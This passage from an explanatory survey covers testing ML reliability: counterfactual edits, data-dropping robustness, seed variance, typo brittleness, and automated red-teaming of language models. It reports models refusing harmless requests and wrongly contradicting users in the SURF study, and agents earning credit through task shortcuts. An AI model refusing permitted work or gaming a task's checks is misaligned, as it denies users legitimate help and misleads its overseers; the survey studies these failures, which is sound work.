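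Of the 119 explanations tested, 48 did not recur in any new task, 20 recurred often enough to meet the criterion, and 26 recurred less often. The other 25 had too few new tasks to judge. A plausible explanation of one failure is therefore a poor guide to what the agent will do next. The test can also miss real recurring errors, because an error that occurs in 30% of similar tasks will be absent from all three new tasks about a third of the time.

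Automatically built tests also need checking. In 1,451 rounds of building tasks, a reviewing model rejected 638 candidates that had passed the automatic checks, most often because an agent could get credit by taking a shortcut.

### Changing only the suspected feature

A fresh sample can show that a group's higher error rate isn't due to chance, but it can't show which of the group's shared features causes the errors. If front-to-back X-rays also tend to be blurrier, a network would make more errors on new ones whether it relied on the position or struggled with blur. To tell which is the cause, an assessor needs pairs of inputs that differ only in the suspected feature.

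Suppose an assessor digitally removes the buckle from 200 photographs of purses. The network's answer changes from right to wrong on 40 of them and from wrong to right on 6, so its error rate rises by 17 percentage points (34/200). If removing the buckle had no effect, the 46 changes would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in a million trials. Because the edit itself might have confused the network, the assessor also erases an equally large patch of the strap as a control. This changes 9 answers from right to wrong and 7 from wrong to right. The small net effect suggests that the extra errors came from the loss of the buckle rather than from the editing.

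In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated such tests for text. They studied networks that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model proposed patterns as short programs, such as a check for negative words. Ten patterns passed statistical tests on two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrote sentences to remove each pattern while keeping the right answer, and the researchers measured how the tested network's probabilities changed.

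The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns on one network, BERT, but only six on another, RoBERTa. One pattern was confirmed on neither, although it multiplied the odds of a contradiction in the training data by ten, so a strong correlation in the data doesn't show that a network uses it. In a test on film reviews, the edits confirmed none of 13 patterns. This is the right result because the patterns were words that express the reviewer's opinion, and an edit that keeps the opinion has to replace them with similar words.

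In a check of 100 edits, 94 kept the right answer. When patterns occurred in the same sentence, Ravuru and Srivastava removed them together, so part of the effect measured for one pattern may be due to another.

Images are harder to edit without unintended changes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends changing only one concept per image. But *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) shows that when an earlier method made young faces look old, it added dark patches to some women's chins, because beards are correlated with age in the photographs of men. If a network then changed its answer, it might have been responding to the patches rather than to age.

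The new tasks in ProbeAgent all keep the suspected trigger, so they can show that an error recurs but not that the trigger causes it. Establishing the cause would also require matched tasks without the trigger.

A full confirmation combines these checks:

1. Write the description as a rule that someone can apply without seeing the model's answers.
2. Collect new inputs that fit the rule and others that don't. About 200 of each give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 10% at the 5% level. A correction for several groups requires more.
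3. Correct for every description tested, including those that failed.
4. Make pairs that differ only in the suspected feature, and add control edits of similar size.
5. Have people check that each edit leaves the right answer unchanged.

### When a repair works and when the error moves

A repair is most likely to work if the named feature causes the errors and the rest of the input is enough to answer correctly. Zhang and colleagues identified bicycles partly hidden by a person as a failure mode of a detector and gave such images more weight in training. This raised the detector's average precision (a standard accuracy score) on bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while extra training on all bicycle images raised it only to 28.6. Jain and colleagues added generated images that matched the captions for hard cases, and this improved accuracy on those cases more than adding generic images did. Adding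 images that matched the captions for easy cases had no such advantage on easy cases.

Repairing a feature that the model doesn't use achieves little. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained a film-review classifier to ignore the patterns that had failed the editing test, its accuracy stayed at about 92%. For BERT, where the edits had confirmed most patterns, the best repair raised accuracy on a test of misleading word overlap from 52.4% to 65.0% and lowered accuracy on ordinary data by at most 1.2 points.

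Removing one shortcut leads to different errors if another shortcut still fits the training data. In the earlier example of stars and moons, varying the positions stops a network from classifying by location, but the network can still count white pixels. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites a finding that reducing one shortcut made models depend more on others.

Errors can also move between groups of people. Ravuru and Srivastava used the same method to repair a classifier of toxic comments with two sets of patterns, their own and a simpler list of words. With their own patterns, the classifier raised fewer false alarms on harmless comments that mentioned any of eight identities, such as a religion, but missed more toxic comments about all eight. An assessor who measured only false alarms would have called this an improvement, so the check after a repair has to cover every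 group and both kinds of error. It also has to include a new search for shortcuts, because the next one may affect a group that nobody has named yet.

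## Testing whether a result depends on a few training examples

Besides changing a model's inputs, an assessor can remove a small share of its training examples and check whether a conclusion still holds. The conclusion may be a prediction, an estimated effect or a claim that one model is better than another. People decline to answer or records get lost, so real datasets always lack some examples, and the missing ones may not be typical.

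Suppose 1,000 measurements of how much a new model improves on an old one have a mean of 0.02, and the ten largest are about 3 each. The measurements add up to 20, but the ten largest add up to about 30, so the other 990 add up to about −10 and have a mean of about −0.01. Removing 1% of the data would therefore make the new model look worse than the old one instead of better.

### Finding the most influential points

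Most analyses are too complicated for anyone to spot the decisive points by eye, and trying every subset takes too long. There are over a billion ways to drop 4 points out of 400, which would take 33 years at one analysis per second. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a fast approximation:

1. Express the conclusion as a number and a threshold. For the claim that an effect is positive, the number is the estimated effect and the threshold is zero.
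2. Give every data point a weight of 1, and compute how fast the number changes as each weight changes. This derivative is the point's influence score.
3. Sort the scores and choose the points whose removal would push the number furthest towards the threshold, up to the permitted share.
4. Add up their scores to predict the total change.
5. Refit the model without those points. If the conclusion changes, it is definitely fragile, however rough the prediction was.

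For the mean of n values, the influence score of a value x is (x − mean)/n. Each value of 3 in the example scores (3 − 0.02)/1,000 = 0.00298, so the method predicts that dropping all ten will lower the mean by 0.0298, to −0.0098. Recomputing the mean without them gives −0.0101.

Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a trial of small loans in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The trial estimated that access to loans changed business profit by −$4.55 per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. Dropping a single household changed the estimate to +$0.40, which is not very surprising, since the original estimate was less than one standard error from zero. But dropping 15 households raised it to $7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant benefit. Some other results they examined held even when 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

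Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove this sensitivity. If values follow a normal distribution, dropping the largest 1% lowers their mean by about 0.027 standard deviations, however many values there are. With a million measurements, a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1, the mean is 20 standard errors above zero, yet dropping the largest 10,000 lowers it to about −0.007. The standard error does not reflect this sensitivity because it measures how much the mean would vary between random samples from the same population, and the test deliberately removes the most favourable cases. For any distribution, dropping 1% of the values can shift the mean by at most about 0.1 standard deviations, so a mean further from zero than that would keep its sign.

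### Two votes that change the top language model

Public leaderboards often rank language models by votes, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The usual ranking method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each language model a score θ and sets the probability that model i beats model j to 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the approximation to look for votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model, then recomputed each ranking without those votes to confirm the change.

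| Platform | Judge | Votes dropped | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

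The top two models on Chatbot Arena were both preview versions of GPT-4. In each of the two decisive votes, a preview had lost to a much lower-ranked model. The researchers had GPT-5.1 compare the answers from those votes, and both times it picked the preview's answer as the one a typical user would have preferred.

Dropping votes at random has far less effect. When the researchers dropped a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's human votes, about 575, the top model stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. On every other platform, it stayed the same in all 100. Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking that treats models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied. Changing which models tied for first in that ranking required dropping 29 votes.

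The ranking was sensitive partly because the top models were nearly equal. Changing the leader took 38 votes after the researchers removed every contest involving the second-placed model, and 63 after they removed the second to fifth models. Dropping 17 of 109,892 basketball games likewise changed the top team in an NBA ranking. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is steadier because it uses carefully designed questions and expert judges. But it also compares only six models, so wider gaps between them could be another reason.

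These votes are for older models, so the exact counts do not apply to current leaderboards. Dropping votes also can't show whether rewording the prompts would change a ranking.

### Outliers that the approximation misses

An influence score measures the effect of slightly reducing a point's weight, which can be very different from the effect of removing the point. Consider a regression line through the origin, whose slope is the sum of x·y divided by the sum of x². Suppose that for 100 ordinary points, x·y sums to −100 and x² sums to 100, so the slope is −1. Adding two outliers at (100, 100) raises the slope to 19,900/20,100 ≈ 0.99.

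The line now passes so close to the outliers that their influence scores are tiny. Together, the scores predict that removing both points would lower the slope by 0.01, but removing them lowers it by 1.99, back to −1. Even the exact effect of removing either outlier alone is a drop of only 0.01, because the other one keeps the line close to where it was, which statisticians call masking.

Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, tested several methods on data with such problems. In one test, adding a single extreme point to 1,000 others changed the fitted slope from about −1 to about 1, but the approximation selected a different point to drop. In another, ten distant points raised the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. The approximation selected some of them along with some ordinary points, so refitting without the selected points did not reverse the slope's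 sign. It failed in the same way when the ordinary points had almost no variation in x, which left their own slope poorly determined.

A greedy search removes the most influential point, refits the model and repeats. It passed all of the tests, but it can still miss the most influential set because the best single point to remove may not belong to the best group of three. The approximation can therefore show that a conclusion is fragile, just as an attack can show that a classifier is, but failing to find an influential set does not show that the conclusion is robust.

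### Exact searches and guarantees

For one coefficient of a linear regression, Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, showed how to find the most influential set of any chosen size exactly. They first subtract the effects of other variables from x and y. Removing a set S then lowers the coefficient by

(sum of x·r over the points in S) / (sum of x² over the points that remain),

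where r is a point's distance above the original line. For the two outliers above, this is 199/100 = 1.99, the true change. The influence scores had divided the same 199 by 20,100, the sum of x² before the removal.

To find the k points whose removal changes the result most, the method starts with a guess η for the largest possible change. It gives each point the score x·r + η·x², takes the k highest, computes the change from removing them, and uses that as the next η. When the set stops changing, no other set of that size has a larger effect. With a million points and sets of up to 100,000, this took less than 0.2 seconds. On data from a loan trial in Mongolia, a greedy search made an early choice it could not undo and fell further behind the exact search as the set grew. The exact method doesn't cover models such as neural networks, where the effect of removing points has no such simple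 formula.

*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) presents algorithms that prove a minimum number of data points that must be removed to reverse a result, even in regressions with hundreds of variables. One study it checks had found that dictatorships publish less accurate growth figures than democracies. Earlier methods could reverse this finding by removing 2.8% of the data. The new algorithm proved that removing 0.7% or less can't reverse it, but whether an amount between the two would be enough is unknown. For one regression in a study of cash payments to poor families, the proven minimum matched the smallest set found by searching, which was 5 of 4,543 points.

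### Fragile conclusions and errors in use

Fragility often comes from a few extreme values or from related examples. In *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025) proved that an ordinary least-squares regression on independent, well-behaved data is very unlikely to change much when only a tiny fraction of the points is dropped. The example of a million measurements is consistent with this result because it drops a fixed 1%.

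Earlier tests had found two studies fragile, one of cash payments and one of growth figures. In the cash-payment study, many of the decisive points had values 5 to 10 standard deviations above the mean. In the growth study, the decisive points came from only a few countries and years. Fitting the regressions with a Huber loss, which reduces the influence of extreme values, increased the number of points that had to be removed to reverse the results, by a factor of two to six in the first study and by over 50% in the second.

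Even random data have a most influential set, so an assessor may want to know whether that set's influence is unusually large. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, split the rest of the data into blocks, find the largest influence in each, and use extreme value theory to estimate how often chance would produce an influence as large as the one observed. If chance is an unlikely explanation, the assessor should check the points for duplicates, recording errors or a shared source.

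The fact that a result depends on a few data points is weak evidence of how often a model will be wrong. If changing two votes can reverse a ranking, we can't tell from the votes which model is better, but both may be excellent. If each model would win about half of the contests between them, a user who picks the slightly worse one loses almost nothing.

Researchers can also apply the test to a single prediction, by finding the fewest training examples whose removal would change it. A prediction that depends on only a few examples can still be correct. For example, a medical model may correctly recognise a rare disease because five of its training cases had it. Depending on so few cases is a reason to check their labels, and to expect errors on patients whose symptoms differ from all five.

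A prediction can also be wrong even if many training examples would have to be removed to change it. A model that identifies cows by grass may have learned this from thousands of photographs, so dropping 1% of them would change nothing, and the model would still miss cows on beaches. Detecting shortcuts like this requires testing the model on new inputs rather than removing training examples.

### Models that differ only in random seed

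The influence calculation assumes that the fitted model changes smoothly as the weights of the data points change. Neural-network training often violates this assumption, so a safer check is to retrain the network without the suspected examples. But retraining with a different random seed can change the network's answers even when the data stay the same, because the seed determines the network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the examples.

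D'Amour and colleagues used this method to detect underspecified training in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. Copies of a model that scored alike on the usual test performed differently under stress tests.

Suppose ten copies of a classifier all score 90% on the usual test. If every copy scores about 70% on night photographs, the cause is probably something they share, such as a lack of night photographs in the training data. If their scores range from 55% to 85%, performance at night depends on chance differences in training. The developer can then use night photographs set aside for that purpose to choose a better copy.

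### Evidence from larger language models

Language models trained from scratch seem fairly stable on average. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) trained nine new copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Most copies developed in very similar ways, though a few were outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that different copies gave to the next token. The copies first grew more alike and then diverged. Larger models became more alike again late in training, but smaller ones never did. Predictions of rare words remained less consistent than those of common ones.

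A stable average across tests can hide an unstable result on one of them. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether language models benefit from training on artificial sequences first. Three models trained without this step averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on standard tasks, and adding it raised these averages by 1.7 to 1.9 points. But its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single pair of runs could have suggested either harm or benefit.

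Results can vary much more with fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller dataset. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance in accuracy of up to 18.22 across five seeds (a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points). *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. All three copies reasoned entirely in Greek and at similar length, but the share of responses without the required answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. This variation invalidated five conclusions the researchers had already written down.

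*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that comparisons of medical-imaging models should include variation between seeds, which raises the amount of evidence needed to call one model better. Seed variation also matters when testing the effect of removing training examples. If removing 50 examples lowers a network's accuracy by one point, but changing the seed often shifts it by two, one retraining isn't enough to tell whether those examples mattered. The assessor has to train several copies with the examples and several without, and compare their average accuracy.

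## Testing language models for brittleness

Text has no equivalent of changing every pixel in an image by 8/255. The smallest possible edit, a single character, can be a harmless typo ("reaspn" for "reason") or can reverse the meaning ("it is now safe" to "it is not safe"). Assessors therefore define perturbation sets for text by the kind of change, and must check that each change leaves the right answer the same.

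### Typos, padding, added context and paraphrase

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, a set of tests from Meta, use four kinds of change:

- word-level changes, such as typos, extra spaces, split or merged words, and missing short words like "of"
- padding, which puts spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the prompt
- added context, such as a persona for the model to adopt or an emotional appeal
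- paraphrase, which asks the same question in other words.

Typos can do more harm than a reader would expect because a language model processes tokens, not letters. A misspelled word often splits into fragments that were rare in the model's training data. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one word in ten. On school maths problems, the small model Qwen3.5-9B got 84.5% right without typos and 70.6% when they replaced one letter in each chosen word with one from a neighbouring key. Swapping two adjacent letters instead reduced accuracy to 56.9%. Adding fillers such as "um" made the prompts longer, but accuracy was still 84.0%.

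A graded stress test alters problems with increasing severity, but a language model asked for a drastic rewording may write a mild one. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, therefore sets the severity level for most kinds of change by measuring how much of the text changed. The collapse point is the first level at which the tested model's accuracy falls below 80% of its score on unaltered problems. For a model that starts at 90%, this is the first level at which accuracy is below 72%.

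All four models that Golsefid tested reached their collapse point when the prompt contained instructions that conflicted with the task. The right answer is debatable in such cases, since models should usually follow instructions. The models also did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, which should have changed their output. They calculated an answer instead of pointing out that the premise was impossible.

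### Checking that the right answer is unchanged

Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 2,400 questions altered by the four riskiest word-level changes. It found only five that had lost information needed for the answer, for example because a split had broken up the phrase "greater than". From this, they reported that 99.8% of the changes were valid. But the judge disagreed with human experts on 6% of a smaller sample, so the check supports the claim that most of the changes are harmless but can't establish an error rate as low as 0.2%.

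*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) describes a stricter procedure. One model reworded 285 prompts, and two others independently checked the meaning, the constraints of the task and the quality of the English. This left 262 prompts. The researchers also read 50 of the rewordings and found no change of meaning, although by the 3/n rule up to 6% of rewordings could still be faulty.

Swaps in numbers need special care because they can change the problem itself. Swapping the digits of 48, for example, gives 84, and the problem then has a different answer. In a sample of maths problems that Zhu and colleagues analysed, swaps in numbers turned a right answer into a wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other swaps. Some of the measured loss is therefore not brittleness. Brittlebench avoids this by keeping typos out of equations and mathematical expressions.

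A paraphrase can also make a question easier, and *perturber* (2026), a tool for altering text, comes with a warning about this. Romanou and colleagues suggest that a language model's rewordings may standardise the language. In their tests, paraphrasing raised one model's score by up to 3.2 percentage points.

### Separating wording from difficulty

A model's results on a test vary for two reasons. Some questions are harder than others, and a model may answer the same question correctly in one wording but not in another. Romanou and colleagues separate the two. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

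Var(Y) = Var over questions of [average of Y over wordings] + average over questions of [Var of Y over wordings].

The first term measures item difficulty and the second measures prompt sensitivity. If the model answers a question correctly in a fraction p of wordings, the variance over wordings is p(1 − p).

Suppose a model answers four questions correctly in 100%, 100%, 0% and 50% of wordings. Only the last question contributes to the second term. It contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the average over the four questions is 0.0625. The model is right 62.5% of the time overall, so the total variance is 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. Wording therefore explains 0.0625/0.234, or 27%, of the variance, and difficulty explains the rest.

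In Romanou and colleagues' tests, wording explained about half of the variance for most of the open-weight models, and more than a quarter for the two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A large share can come from only a few questions. If a model answers 98 of 100 questions correctly in every wording and the other two correctly in half of the wordings, wording explains 51% of the variance. Assessors should therefore also report the loss of accuracy.

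The researchers also ran each wording only once. If a model is guessing, its answers will differ between wordings even when the wording has no effect, and the calculation counts that randomness as prompt sensitivity. Running the original prompt several times would show how much of the variation is random.

### Brittlebench results by model

The table gives each model's average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests and the percentage points it lost under the most harmful change of each kind.

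| Model | Clean accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
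| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by similar amounts. But the default typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of an error, which is far messier than most people's typing. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 4.3 points to these typos and 6.5 points to runs of extra spaces.

Romanou and colleagues report that the largest loss of average accuracy was about 21%. In their table, the largest loss is for Llama 3.1 8B with five quotation marks added to each end of the prompt. Part of this loss probably comes from the scoring, because the program accepts only an answer letter inside a special tag. When the prompts also contained worked examples, the same padding reduced the model's score to 10.7%, well below the 20–25% expected from guessing among four or five options, so either many responses lacked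 an answer that the program could read or the model chose wrong options far more often than it would by chance.

A single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This may be less serious than it sounds, as with leaderboards that a few votes can overturn. The two 70B Llama models are less than two points apart, so a small difference in their losses is enough to swap their ranks. The calculation did not include the commercial models.

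GPT-5's results are limited evidence of its best performance, because it ran with minimal reasoning and scored lower on the unaltered questions than the smallest Qwen model. The difference in word-level losses between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 is also uncertain. When the researchers resampled the six tests, the 95% intervals were 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude.

For Qwen 3 8B on the general-knowledge test MMLU, some pairs of changes reduced accuracy by up to about 45%, much more than either change alone. Testing each change separately can therefore miss the worst cases.

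### Newer models

Newer models have since replaced both commercial models in Brittlebench, and there is little evidence about how the leading models of late 2026 respond to rewording. *AlienBench* (2026), which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, asks models to describe a creature from another planet and scores how novel the creature's structure is. Across six wordings of the request, Opus 5.5's average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and Astra's from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus 5.5 scored higher on four wordings and Astra on two.

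These differences are large, but each new wording had only ten responses per model. A creative task also has no single right answer, so a different response to "organism" than to "creature" isn't necessarily a failure.

Claude Opus 4.7 seems steadier on a narrower task. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026), the model judged 234 database queries under five versions of its instructions. Its agreement with people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. The paper calls the model stable because the confidence intervals overlap. But the model judged the same queries each time, so counting how many verdicts changed would be a more sensitive test.

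### Does longer reasoning help?

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Romanou and colleagues tested it on Claude Opus 4.5 using inputs with typos, extra spaces and missing short words. These errors lowered accuracy from 92.00% to 89.21% without chain-of-thought prompting and from 93.02% to 90.64% with it. The prompting therefore raised accuracy both with and without the errors, but reduced the loss by only 0.41 percentage points, or about 15%.

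Zhu and colleagues found a larger loss with reasoning. They ran GPT-5.4 on four tests of 100 questions each, first with its built-in reasoning off and then with it set to high.

| GPT-5.4 setting | No typos | Wrong neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| High reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

They suggest that early misreadings spread through the longer chain of steps. With only 400 questions, chance could explain much of the difference between the two settings. The result is still evidence against assuming that more reasoning will correct for typos.

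Chain-of-thought prompting can make a model more accurate even when it increases the accuracy lost to typos. When GPT-4o answered maths problems directly, it got 42% right without typos and 40% right with swapped letters. With chain-of-thought prompting, it got 90% and 70% right. Comparing only the drops in accuracy, 2 points and 20 points, would favour direct answering, even though chain-of-thought prompting was more accurate in both conditions.

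### Predicting the output of altered programs

Testing models on programs avoids some of the problems of natural language, because running the code gives the right answer. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict what short Python programs would return. They then gave 684 programs ten new inputs each and recorded the correct outputs. In a separate test, they kept the input but restructured the code or renamed its variables, and confirmed that the program's output stayed the same.

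| Model | Original task | New inputs | All new inputs of a program right | Restructured code | Renamed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 80% | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97% | 97% | 83% | 88% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 97% | 96% | 98% |

The last two columns measure brittleness as defined here. New inputs change the right answer, so they instead test whether a model that can predict one output of a program can also predict others.

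GPT-5.2 must have handled many programs reliably and failed repeatedly on others, because it got all ten new inputs right for 56% of programs. If it had an independent 80% chance of getting each input right, it would have done so for only about 10%.

Surprisingly, the smaller GPT-5 Nano did better than GPT-5.2 on altered tasks. Spiess and colleagues suggest that compressing a model may make it generalise better. But they used the default settings for all three commercial models, and a simpler possibility is that these settings gave GPT-5.2 less reasoning.

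Another result casts doubt on GPT-5.2's original 99% accuracy. When the researchers added instructions to track data types and possible errors, its accuracy on the original inputs fell to 76%, the same as on new inputs. The model may have been trained on the published programs and answers, and reproduced those answers only when given the familiar prompt. If so, 76–80% is a better estimate of its skill than 99%.

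The study also shows that unclear instructions can make a model look weaker than it is. On inputs that make a program crash, GPT-5.2 predicted the right error only 15% of the time when the prompt requested an output value and didn't mention errors. Adding an instruction to report errors raised this to 81%.

### Using one language model to test another

Fixed lists of changes reveal only the failures that someone thought to test for. In 2022, Perez and colleagues published an early method in which one language model writes test questions for another. In general, this kind of training works as follows:

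1. A tester model writes many inputs.
2. The target model answers them.
3. A judge, usually a third model, scores each answer against a written description of the failure.
4. Training makes the tester more likely to write inputs like those with high scores.
5. A separate reward or rule discourages inputs that repeat earlier ones.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) applies the idea to factual questions. Its tester rewords questions that the target had answered correctly, and a rewording counts as a failure only if it keeps the question's meaning and the target now answers wrongly. More capable targets usually had lower error rates on a single rewording, but they still failed on some questions when the tester could choose the worst of several.

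*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SURF, a tool that searches for prompts without training the tester. It starts from a list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". In each round, a language model typically writes 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes, and a judge scores the target's answers from 0 to 100. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts and weights each attribute by the total score of the kept prompts that contain it. For example, an attribute in two kept prompts that scored 80 and 90 has a weight of 170. The next round will draw it almost three times as often as an attribute in only one kept prompt, which scored 60.

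Such searches tend to settle on one kind of failure, like a GAN with mode collapse. Murray and colleagues usually ran 15 searches in parallel because each one ended up in a different area. An assessor can also group the resulting prompts by meaning and count the groups.

When failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a target fails on 1% of 10,000 prompts, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 2% of the good answers. It will flag 100 real failures and 198 good answers, so about two thirds of the reports will be wrong. Selecting for high scores makes this worse, because the tester can learn to write prompts whose answers the judge misgrades. As with generated images, people need to check a sample of the reported failures, and the tester should rerun each prompt to see whether the failure recurs.

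### Misplaced behaviours and their training data

After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. They usually combine many datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. Murray and colleagues argue that models also learn accidental features of these datasets, or "chunks", and then use a whole behaviour whenever the associated feature appears, which is a form of shortcut learning.

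For example, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 says no and then gives 13 as the correct answer. The researchers used SURF to look for five behaviours where they did not belong. Each search returned 75 prompts, and the table shows the share of them that produced the behaviour.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded maths |
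|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 39% | 91% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1% | 9% | 39% | 32% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 23% | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 | 13% | 12% | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100% | 13% | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Tülu 3 | 97% | 85% | 100% | 47% | 13% |

The search selected prompts because they caused trouble, so these figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. A figure of 100% means that the search easily found 75 harmless requests that the model refused, not that the model refuses every harmless request.

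To test whether the failures depended on exact wording, the researchers reworded each of the top 45 prompts in nine of the searches 20 ways and sampled 100 responses to each rewording. Apart from the maths behaviour, the average failure rates were mostly in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered them only slightly. Some rewordings stop a failure completely. For example, Haiku 4.5 wrongly said no in all 20 runs of "Does 2+5=7?" but in none of "Can 2+5=7?". Adding the standing instructions that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps greatly reduced the failures, so tests without those instructions probably overstate how often app users see these failures.

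Tracing a failure to its source requires the training data, which the companies behind the commercial models keep private. Murray and colleagues therefore used Tülu 3, an open model whose training data is public. Their tool, TURF, finds the 1,000 training responses most similar to the faulty behaviour and counts the features their prompts share. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unneeded code when a request used formal language, and 831 of the 1,000 matching prompts also used formal language. One coding dataset also contained 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of the word "elucidate" in the training data.

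A feature that is common throughout the data will also be common among the matches, so a high count alone doesn't prove the cause. Retraining gives stronger evidence. Tülu 3's data contained about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers removed some of those examples, or added examples that accepted true claims, the model rejected fewer true claims.

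Accidental features can lower test scores too. The researchers rewrote 1,500 logic questions in a style that Tülu 3's training data had paired with one-word answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Another model, Qwen2-7B, changed little. The questions were just as hard as before, but the new style led Tülu 3 to answer without working through the steps.

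### Shallow understanding or flawed tests?

Some researchers conclude from such results that models match patterns instead of reasoning. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) takes this view after finding that accuracy on altered maths problems in Bangla was 20 to 40 points lower than on the originals. Chain-of-thought prompting narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, some of the alterations add a step to the calculation, which makes the problem harder for anyone.

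Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They asked questions in 12 formats. When they scored answers the usual way, by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%. When a language model judged the meaning of each answer instead, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across formats fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between formats rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

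This is strong evidence that bad scoring can make a model look brittle, but steady averages can hide changes on individual questions. When people graded the answers to 50 questions from each of six tests, only 73% of the questions had the same result in all 12 formats. On the rest, the model was right in some formats and wrong in others, and these differences largely cancelled out in the average. Someone who asks a question once gets only one of those results. Hua and colleagues varied only the instructions and format, so their findings don't explain the losses from typos.

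Neither view fits all the evidence. Gemini 3 Pro's near-perfect results on altered programs count against the claim that language models in general lack a stable grasp of code. Haiku 4.5 gives the right sum in the same response in which it says that sum is wrong, so it can do the arithmetic but contradicts people when it shouldn't. But noise can't explain why the same prompts keep causing the same failure even when reworded, or why changing the training data changes how often it happens.

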